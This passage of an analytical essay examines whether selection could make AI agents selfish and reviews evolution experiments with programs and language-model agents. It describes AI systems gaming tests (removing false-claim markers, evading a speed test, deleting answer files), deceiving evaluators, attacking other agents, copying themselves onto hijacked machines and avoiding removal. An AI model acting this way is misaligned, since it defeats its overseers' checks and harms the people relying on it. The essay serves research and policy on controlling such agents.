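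The comparison with farm animals doesn't settle the matter either. People have bred dogs for obedience, so breeders can select for controllability directly if they care enough about it. The Price equation shows how much they have to care. Suppose developers favour variants for both ability and obedience, giving ability a weight of *a* and obedience a weight of *b*. Both traits have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.4, so abler variants tend to be less obedient. If variants pass on both traits unchanged, average obedience changes by

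*b* − 0.4*a*

in each generation. It falls if obedience counts for less than 40% as much as ability, even though the developers always prefer the more obedient of two equally able variants.

In their published reply, Müller and colleagues state that usefulness trades off against controllability, which would make the correlation between them negative. Boudry cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argues that competition is pushing companies towards better-aligned models and that newer models do better on alignment tests. If customers find controllable models more useful, the correlation could be positive, and selection for usefulness would make AIs easier to control. Neither side offers a measurement of the correlation. It might also change as AIs improve, since a smarter agent understands its instructions better but may also get better at finding ways round them.

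#### Copying outside the companies

Müller and his co-authors object that the domestication argument depends on central control. They write that the situation looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because anyone can easily copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread.

Boudry answers that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either. Thousands of people made their own choices, often without much thought, and still domesticated crops and dogs. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, so AIs are less likely to converge on one selfish type.

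Having many breeders is different from having none, but the point about their different tastes concerns the typical AI. A single dangerous lineage could do serious harm. If a million people modify an open model and one in 100,000 of them tries to make an agent that spreads by itself, that is ten people. Any of them might release an agent that copies itself into many countries, whereas a vicious dog endangers one neighbourhood. Boudry himself finds it plausible that somebody will eventually release a feral AI, by accident or out of malice.

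#### Users who want harmful traits

Companies may breed docile models, but other people can then select for other traits. A social media platform may favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters. Müller and his co-authors argue that this later selection can bring back selfish traits.

Boudry says that this is still breeding, by people who want those traits, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He sees no use in calling the results selfish. People breed cocker spaniels because they like floppy ears, and it adds nothing to say that the dogs' genes manipulate people into copying them by making the dogs cute.

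His answer is about how to explain the harm and doesn't reduce it. But the explanation affects the remedy. A government can fine a company or change the law when a trait spreads because the company profits from it, whereas there may be nobody to fine when the trait spreads because copies that have it survive better.

#### Judging AIs by their behaviour

According to the published reply, breeders may also miss rare catastrophic failures, because they will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour without knowing what causes it. They face the same difficulty as an agent that tests its own successor. An AI can pass thousands of tests and still have a flaw that would appear every day once people used it widely, so testing hardly selects against such flaws.

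Boudry responds that until very recently breeders had only appearance and behaviour to go on. They bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This fairly answers the claim that such selection is blind, but it is less reassuring about safety. In their paper, he and Friederich mention that potato breeders often produced poisonous plants by accident, when a dormant gene became active again. A grower can try a new potato in one field first, whereas a company can put a new AI model in front of millions of people on the day it is released.

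#### Deception

Müller and his co-authors add that models already deceive people and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour can survive ordinary safety training, so people choosing among AI systems may not know which traits they are selecting. Boudry thinks that current models only appear to deceive. In his view, they learned from human writing, so they continue a story about a scheming AI with more scheming, just as they would continue a romance with declarations of love. He also points out that companies retrain models that seem deceptive, which selects against deception.

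The authors reply that it doesn't matter whether deception evolved or came from training, because either kind gives an AI leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to copy itself with heritable differences. Boudry answers that fooling people doesn't affect how far a deployed model will spread, so deception serves no interest of the model's own.

But deception can help an AI win its evaluators' approval before deployment, as in Harris's model, and the company may then build its next AI from that one. Retraining counteracts this only if the evaluators notice the deception.

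Boudry and Friederich's stronger argument is that an AI that hides selfish aims from its breeders must already have them, so deception can't explain how breeding produced those aims. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. They don't rule out a catastrophe in which training produces a deceptive AI in some other way, but they set it aside because natural selection wouldn't be responsible.

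### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and his co-authors see some current research as "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry considers the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, the most innovative of their examples, but he regards it as a breeder scenario.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that started with a single coding agent, built around a language model that stayed the same throughout. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed program chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. The parent studied its own test records, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its code to produce a new agent. The new agent took a set of programming tests and joined the archive only if it ran properly and could still edit code. Scores on SWE-bench, a set of tasks fixing faults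 in real software, rose from 20% to 50%.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the AI supplied the variation, while people controlled selection. An agent couldn't decide to reproduce, and it couldn't change how the program chose parents. The program also gave agents fewer chances to reproduce once they had several offspring, which would slow down any variant that was taking over. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes programs that a central process scores and selects in rounds from programs that copy themselves for as long as they survive. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the first kind, so Boudry's reading is the better one.

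However, developers can choose the tests and still not get the traits they want. In another experiment, the developers used the system to reduce false claims, such as an agent saying that it had run tests when it hadn't. According to The Decoder, the system sometimes removed the markers used to detect these claims, which improved its score without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out properties such as safety, misalignment could grow from one generation to the next. They ran their experiments in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

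A later paper, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also let the agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. The agents added a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance. The improved procedure still helped when the researchers moved it from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to marking mathematics. The tests stayed fixed, and the method of choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers explored whether the system could improve that method too.

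People can give up control over how AI agents evolve and still control whether they are copied. If agents could rewrite their own tests, nobody would be choosing which traits succeed, but researchers could still end the experiment by stopping the program.

### An agent that spreads by pleasing its users

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen supports Boudry and Friederich. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that AI systems spread by satisfying their users, so selection makes them submissive and even sycophantic rather than domineering.

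Suppose a companion chatbot gains users only through recommendations. One version gains 15% new users a month and loses 15% of its existing users, so its number of users stays the same. Another version tells users that their friends don't really understand them. It also gains 15% a month but loses only 10%, so it grows by 5% a month. If both start with the same number of users, the version that isolates people has about three times as many after two years.

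Every copy of this chatbot runs because somebody wanted it, but no user tried to create a chatbot that isolates people. The company may not have intended this either, if it just kept the version that lost fewer customers. Darwin called this kind of process unconscious selection and placed it between methodical breeding, in which the breeder has a result in mind, and natural selection.

The chatbot is tame in the sense that the company can withdraw it. It may still be bad for its users. Heylighen warns that sycophantic chatbots have encouraged delusions and suicidal thoughts in some people. Human choice may therefore protect people from an AI that seeks power but not from one that gives them what they want.

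### How self-copying weakens the breeder's control

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the companion chatbot both depend on people to keep the process going. Agents that copy themselves depend on people less, to varying degrees. Alice's OpenClaw agent copied itself only because she asked it to. An agent that earns money and rents its own servers still has to satisfy its customers, who unknowingly act as breeders by choosing which agents to pay. An agent on hijacked machines can keep running without satisfying anyone.

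Self-copying can outweigh human preferences well before people stop copying agents. Suppose people copy an obedient agent at a rate of 0.10 per day and a disobedient variant at 0.02 per day, and remove both equally fast. If people make all the copies, the obedient agent spreads faster. If the disobedient variant also copies itself, a self-copying rate of 0.08 per day is enough to match the obedient agent's growth. If it copied itself at 0.15 per day, it would go from one copy in a thousand to half of all copies in about 99 days, even though people still copied the obedient agent at five times the rate. People could remove disobedient copies faster, but only those they recognised, which would favour copies that are hard to recognise.

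Escaped AI agents might stay somewhat tame. A reader of Boudry's essay comments that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. Wolves, which people never bred, are much more hostile. Any feral AI would descend from AIs that people had selected for helpfulness, and exact copying could preserve this trait better than DNA does. But the agents that escape are unlikely to be typical, because an agent that never copied itself without permission would stay where its operator put it. The first feral agents would probably be the least obedient ones, or ones whose restraints people had deliberately removed.

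Boudry and Friederich also consider the possibility that AIs escape human control and plan their own evolution. These AIs would choose which changes to make and which successors to keep. Because this selection wouldn't be blind, Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect it to produce selfishness as blind selection does. This possibility fits neither the breeder scenario nor the ecosystem scenario well, because there is a breeder, but it is an AI. The outcome would depend on the AI's goals. A misaligned agent that bred its successors carefully might preserve its harmful aim for longer than blind selection would.

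### How near the danger is

Both sides favour a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but they disagree about how soon such agents might start to reproduce in the wild. Müller and his co-authors asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 first appeared. Boudry objects that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and his co-authors reply that they meant that people had known the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have limited them through stricter regulation. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, and he expects it to be just as hard to foresee which feral AIs will cause trouble.

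The authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, including the one by Air and colleagues, as evidence that the threat is near. Air's agents were following instructions on machines the researchers had rented, so the experiment shows that agents can spread, but not that any have left human control.

The disagreement is partly about which event is being predicted. Müller and colleagues are mostly asking when AIs could start to copy themselves without control. Boudry is mostly asking when natural selection could give them drives of their own. He says this would take thousands of generations in one essay and millions in another. At one hour per generation, a thousand generations would take about six weeks, and a million would take 114 years. His estimate therefore supports the view that the danger is remote only if the higher figure is right. A trait that helps copies escape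 removal could also become common after only a few attempts to remove them, long before AIs evolved anything like an animal's drives.

They also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which Boudry distrusts because it tends to ignore the harm done by holding a technology back. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a special rule.

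This disagreement hardly affects the case for a ban on releasing self-copying agents, because society would lose little by keeping them off the internet. It matters much more for the paper's broader demand that the reproduction of all AI systems stay under central human control. Taken literally, that would seem to rule out releasing open-weight models, which many people use for ordinary work.

### Proposed thresholds

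To act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, regulators would need a way to tell which one they were looking at. Rana and Singh, who work on health research in India, proposed a test in the same journal in July 2026. Regulators would assess the whole system around a model for five properties. The table applies this test to three of the cases above.

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Companion chatbot | Agent on hijacked machines |
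|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new instances by itself | Only when a fixed program selects a parent | No, the company starts them | Yes |
| Passes on lasting traits | Yes, in its code | Yes, when the company builds on a successful version | Yes, in its weights, instructions and notes |
| Produces variation | Agents rewrite their code | Developers try different versions | Copies edit their notes or replace their model |
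| Faces selection | Test scores | Recommendations and lost customers | Speed of copying and avoidance of removal |
| Can act on the outside world | Very little | Mainly through conversation | Yes, through the internet |

A regulator would have to repeat the assessment, because an agent can acquire these properties while it is running. Rana and Singh cite a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during a single run. A regulator who examined only official releases could miss such changes.

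The five properties are better at detecting evolution than at showing who controls it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has most of them to some extent, since Rana and Singh count benchmarks as a form of selection. Their conditions for release deal with control more directly. Developers would have to show that an agent can't obtain cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision. The agent would have to run in an isolated environment, with independent records of its riskier actions, and pass shutdown tests the developers had specified in advance.

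Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds but give no numbers. Regulators could, for example, measure the share of new copies that nobody approved, but they would first have to decide what counts as approval. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nobody approved each new agent individually, but a program the researchers had written selected every parent, and the researchers could stop it at any time.

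## What experiments with evolving programs and AI agents show

Experiments can directly test parts of the arguments about selfish AI, which rely heavily on animals, microbes and equations. Researchers have been evolving self-copying programs since about 1990, and in 2026 several groups ran similar experiments with language models. In some of these experiments the programs copy themselves, as an escaped agent would, while in others the researchers' software copies them, which is closer to breeding.

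### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. The biologist Thomas Ray put one copy into Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Every program received a share of processing time. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. The system also flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3% and 8% of the original program's copies contained a copying error. Ray set these rules but did not choose which programs succeeded.

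In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps of a run, and a single flipped bit could produce one. Each program marked its own parts with short patterns. The flipped bit changed the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the pattern for the end of the program, so the mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions and made offspring without a copying routine. These offspring couldn't copy themselves alone, but Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, so they used the copying routine of any full-length program nearby.

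A short program takes less time to copy, which gave the parasites an advantage in runs where the allocation of processing time favoured small programs. The parasites couldn't take over completely because they stopped multiplying when hosts became scarce. When Ray ran parasites and hosts together without mutation, the numbers of both rose and fell in cycles.

Other programs evolved defences. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites took over the processor of any parasite that used their code and made the processor copy them instead. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, the situation in which Hamilton's rule favours helping. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could copy themselves only when next to others like them. Eventually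 a 27-instruction cheater invaded by placing itself between two cooperating neighbours.

Tierra therefore shows that exploitation and cooperation can both evolve without anybody designing them. Parasites also helped preserve diversity. Ray started one run with programs of 20 different lengths and no mutation, and after 30 million steps only eight lengths were left. When he added a parasite, 16 were left, including the parasite's.

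Ray kept his programs on a simulated computer. He warned that programs evolving in the code of real machines might be hard to eradicate, because they would keep changing. He also doubted that they would evolve much, since almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Agents built on language models partly avoid this problem, because written instructions usually remain usable after a small change.

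### Programs that stopped copying during a test

Avida is a later system of the same kind. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes how its programs copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for the resources they need to do so. Programs that perform certain calculations can run faster, and so copy themselves faster.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop Avida's programs from becoming faster copiers. He wanted to study how the programs coped with mutations without improvements in speed confusing the results. Whenever a program mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

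Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He made the test's inputs vary as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but the programs then evolved to perform the speed-boosting calculations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and afterwards it could copy itself faster than its ancestors. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

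This is the clearest example of incomplete removal selecting for evasion in a population of programs, none of which could have intended to deceive anyone. But the conditions strongly favoured evasion, because Ofria was trying to suppress fast copying, which selection rewards. A company could apply his eventual solution to its own agents by monitoring them in ordinary use. This would be much harder with an escaped lineage, because defenders wouldn't know how fast most of the copies were multiplying.

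Evolution can also defeat a test when people's software does all the copying. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, a candidate repair deleted the files that contained the correct answers, and the scoring software then gave that candidate and its competitors perfect marks.

### Cooperation under energy limits

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, began with 16,384 strings of 32 random bytes and no self-copying program. They ran the strings as code for the Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. In each round, the system gave every string 24 units of energy, joined it to a partner and ran both. Each instruction used one unit, and the string with more energy ran faster. A string could reproduce only by overwriting its partner with its own code. The strings also mutated at random, and strings that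 could copy themselves eventually emerged.

The strings could also evolve an instruction that stole energy. In the main experiments, a program that stole gained 80% of the energy its partner lost, and the rest disappeared. The table shows how much energy a program gains or loses in a round if copying takes 11 units and each theft takes 16.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
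| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains more by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other gain less than two that leave each other's energy alone. In standard models of this dilemma, stealing takes over when programs meet at random and can't remember past encounters. In this experiment, stealing stayed uncommon. When Jha and colleagues introduced a few thieves and switched off mutation, the thieves never exceeded 20% of the population.

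Jha and colleagues explain that theft drains the pair's energy, so thieves often run out before they finish copying themselves. Programs that don't steal build up reserves, run faster in later rounds, and can overwrite a thief before it acts. However, the results don't fully fit this explanation. In runs with different theft sizes, thieves made up 31% of programs on average when a theft took 16 units, 7.5% when it took 24, and 30% when it took 64. If larger thefts simply left thieves with too little energy, their share should have kept falling. Thieves also didn't become more common when they could keep 95% of what they took.

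In a simplified model, the timing of reproduction also matters. If the program with more energy after an encounter reproduces, thieves take over, because they can turn stolen energy into offspring immediately. Cooperators take over if reproduction depends on energy before the encounter. When the timing can also evolve, cooperators win if mutual theft reduces total energy or leaves it unchanged, and the two types coexist if mutual theft increases it.

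The researchers also rewarded pairs of programs for solving arithmetic problems. If both partners solved a joint problem, each received six times the basic energy ration. If both solved separate problems, each received five times the ration. If one solved its own problem while the other solved the joint one, the first received seven times the ration and the other received two. Most programs evolved to solve the joint problem anyway. But when they had to find their own way to pass each other the numbers, success on the joint problem collapsed.

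Stealing did spread in one variant, where the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took a fixed 16 units. Thieves became a large part of the population. Small changes to the rules can determine whether cheating succeeds.

The word "cooperation" also means very little here, because a cooperator still erases its partner and only leaves the energy alone. The cooperator has just put its own code in the partner's place, so that energy may well go to its offspring. Leaving the energy looks more like helping relatives than being kind to strangers, and it gives people little reason to expect similar programs to treat them well.

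### A market that removes bankrupt agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) applied selection to agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit per output token.

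The researchers' software removed bankrupt agents and replaced each with a copy of one of the five most profitable agents. Another instance of Claude rewrote each copy's prompt to create variation. The agents had no memory or feedback, and nobody told them how the market paid, so they couldn't plan to exploit it.

The average agent began with 37% accuracy and used roughly 310 tokens per question, so it lost about 210 units a round in either market. At that rate it would go bankrupt in the fifth round. The agents changed in different directions in the two markets.

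| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No market, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, agents with prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" survived longer. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, and the correlation between an agent's token use and its accuracy was 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore lowered accuracy too, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The experiment shows how strongly such a correlation can affect a trait that nobody is selecting for. The debate about breeding AI for usefulness lacks a similar measurement of the correlation between usefulness and controllability.

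The runs with random removal isolate the effect of rewriting the prompts, which is the transmission term in the Price equation. Accuracy rose in those runs too, but the rise was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes may therefore have come from Claude's tendency to write more careful prompts. The collapse in the other market happened despite that tendency, so it is stronger evidence of selection. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

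Harmful traits spread only because agents were paid for answers that nobody checked. If customers could tell that an agent was right only 10% of the time, most would stop buying from it. The result is most worrying for work that is hard to verify.

The underlying model also affects how agents' behavior changes over generations. Pilgrim and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which the more successful half of a group of agents passed advice to new ones for ten generations. Generosity increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o.

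An agent can also become deceptive without any copying. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents built on six models rewrote their own strategies while competing, and drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could work. Finding many deceptive agents in a real market would therefore not prove that natural selection had produced them, because each might have learned deception separately.

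### Language models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had the models copy themselves. A small model wrote a program that, when run, trained a new model to write the same program, and the cycle repeated. Hintze's software picked each character at random according to the model's probabilities, so the written program sometimes contained a mistake. If the program still worked, the new model inherited the mistake.

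In one experiment, a population of 100 models started from a model that copied its program exactly only 5.5% of the time. Each model received the same amount of computing power, and whatever it had left after its own training determined how many offspring it had, without anyone scoring the models. After 16 generations, the average rate of exact copying had risen to 92%, mainly because two mutations improved the models' training.

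Selection worked much less well in an earlier experiment, in which Hintze's software chose parents by speed alone. One mutant was very fast because it barely trained its offspring. It filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in the seventeenth generation, but its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. This couldn't happen in quite the same way in the wild, where a sterile variant leaves no descendants and nobody gives it extra chances to reproduce.

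#### Traits that nobody selected

Hintze also followed single lineages in which the software kept the fittest of several offspring at each step. One lineage carried the instructions for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The software selected only for success at the game, and the lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one processor.

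Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its fitness. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of them, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. If the rate stayed constant, half of the facts would be altered after about 690 steps. An AI agent's restraints could erode in the same way if it copied itself inexactly and the restraints didn't affect its spread.

A third lineage was selected for copying itself accurately and with little computation. It cut the computation needed for each copy more than 20,000-fold, partly by losing its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The parasites in Tierra also copied themselves more efficiently by becoming simpler.

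#### Evolution that switched itself off

Copying the weights directly takes much less computation than training a new model each time. In another set of experiments, models wrote programs that copied their weights with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, selecting for success at the same game. Accuracy rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated.

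Twelve of those populations survived because they stopped mutating. In each, changes to two characters had turned the instruction that changed the weights into a comment, which the computer ignored. Models with this change spread because their offspring inherited no new faults. After that, every copy was exact and the population stopped evolving. Lehman and colleagues describe an earlier system that also turned off mutation when it could evolve its own mutation rate.

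These results support Yudkowsky's argument that self-copying machines could remain nearly identical, and show that this can happen without an agent planning it. But the changes to the weights were undirected, and most were useless or harmful. An agent that deliberately improved its notes might gain enough from the changes to keep making them.

Hintze also tested whether a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, could teach its offspring what it knew. A new model trained on two billion tokens of its parent's output copied the program well, but it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Producing it took about two days on a rented data-centre processor. A capable agent could copy its weights exactly in much less time, so copying by teaching would be unattractive. Hintze did not test whether a model could copy its weights and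 then train the copy further on material that it also passes on, which might be more practical.

### Why different traits spread

The experiments differ in who made the copies, and also in what the copies inherited.

| Experiment | Who made the copies | What the copies inherited | What spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The programs | Code with occasional errors | Parasitism, defences, cooperation and cheating |
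| Avida | The programs | Code with occasional errors | Fast copying and evasion of the test |
| Energy-limited programs | The programs | Code that they wrote over their partners | Mostly restraint from stealing |
| Simulated market | The researchers' software | A rewritten prompt | Accurate or useless answers, depending on the payments |
| Self-replicating language models | The models, with software to run their code | A program or a set of weights | Better copying, skill at a game, or an end to mutation |

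Self-copying did not always favour harmful traits, which also evolved in programs that people's software copied. How programs earned resources often mattered more than how they were copied. When Ray changed the allocation of processing time to favour large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions instead of small parasites. In the simulated market, similar starting populations became mostly reliable or mostly useless depending on the payment rule. Whoever controls the resources AI agents need to keep running can therefore shape their evolution without examining individual agents, but would not control copies on hijacked machines.

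Cheating spread most easily when it did the cheater little harm. Tierra's parasites used their hosts' code without slowing the hosts down, while a program that stole energy in the energy experiment weakened the partner it needed for its own copying. An AI agent on a hijacked computer might face a similar limit. If it used so much processing power that the owner noticed, it could lose the machine, so selection might favour copies that left the owner's programs running smoothly. Such copies would do less damage to the machine, but they would be harder to find and could still use it to attack someone else.

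For these populations to keep evolving, copying had to preserve successful traits while still allowing new ones to appear. Two of Tierra's populations died out after their programs had grown so long that hardly any copy was free of errors, whereas Hintze's twelve populations stopped changing. In most of these systems, the researchers built in a source of variation. Ray's system flipped bits, another instance of Claude rewrote prompts, and Hintze's software sampled each character at random. An escaped agent that checked its copies against the original would not have such a source of mutations.

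### Agents outside the laboratory

Most of the evolving programs were far too simple to plan, and the agents in the simulated market were able to plan but had no chance to. A capable agent might redesign itself, make agreements with other copies, or decide not to copy itself. It would also start with behaviour learned in training, whereas the programs in *Tapes Together Strong* started as random bytes.

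This starting behaviour can make a large difference before any selection occurs. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill one another to take energy. They didn't tell the agents to survive. In a separate test, two agents had almost no energy left and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while the two Claude models never did. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17%. These are old models, and the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials. Still, the agents began with identical prompts, so evolution within the experiment can't have caused the attacks.

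*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest experiment to conditions outside a laboratory. Six agents based on OpenClaw ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a monthly budget, and running out of money counted as death. The researchers had removed some of OpenClaw's default instructions, including one against self-preservation. The agents rewrote the files that described who they were, changed strategy when websites blocked their attempts to make money, and eventually earned some income from outside the project.

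People repaired these agents' failures and created accounts for them, because an agent can't easily obtain an identity or a digital wallet by itself. Masumori and colleagues followed six individual agents, not generations of copies, so the changes in strategy were adaptation by individuals rather than evolution.

The most valuable missing evidence is therefore a family tree of capable agents that copy themselves for several generations while people try to remove them. It would need to show what each copy inherited, which copies the defenders caught, and why the others survived. Without this record, researchers could not tell why resistant copies had become more common. The copies might have worked out the same defence separately, or one copy might have sent it to all the rest.

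Researchers could use a sealed network to test whether attempts to remove copies make resistance to removal more common. In one group, defenders would remove the copies they could detect. In another, software would remove the same number at random. If resistance became common only in the first group, the defenders' removals would be responsible. To separate selection from learning, the researchers could stop copies in a third group from passing on their notes and see whether resistance still spread.

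Future experiments would also need to let capable agents decide how faithfully to copy themselves, which none of these experiments did. If the agents let their copies change, the family tree of copies would show whether those changes improved their work, helped them avoid removal, or both.
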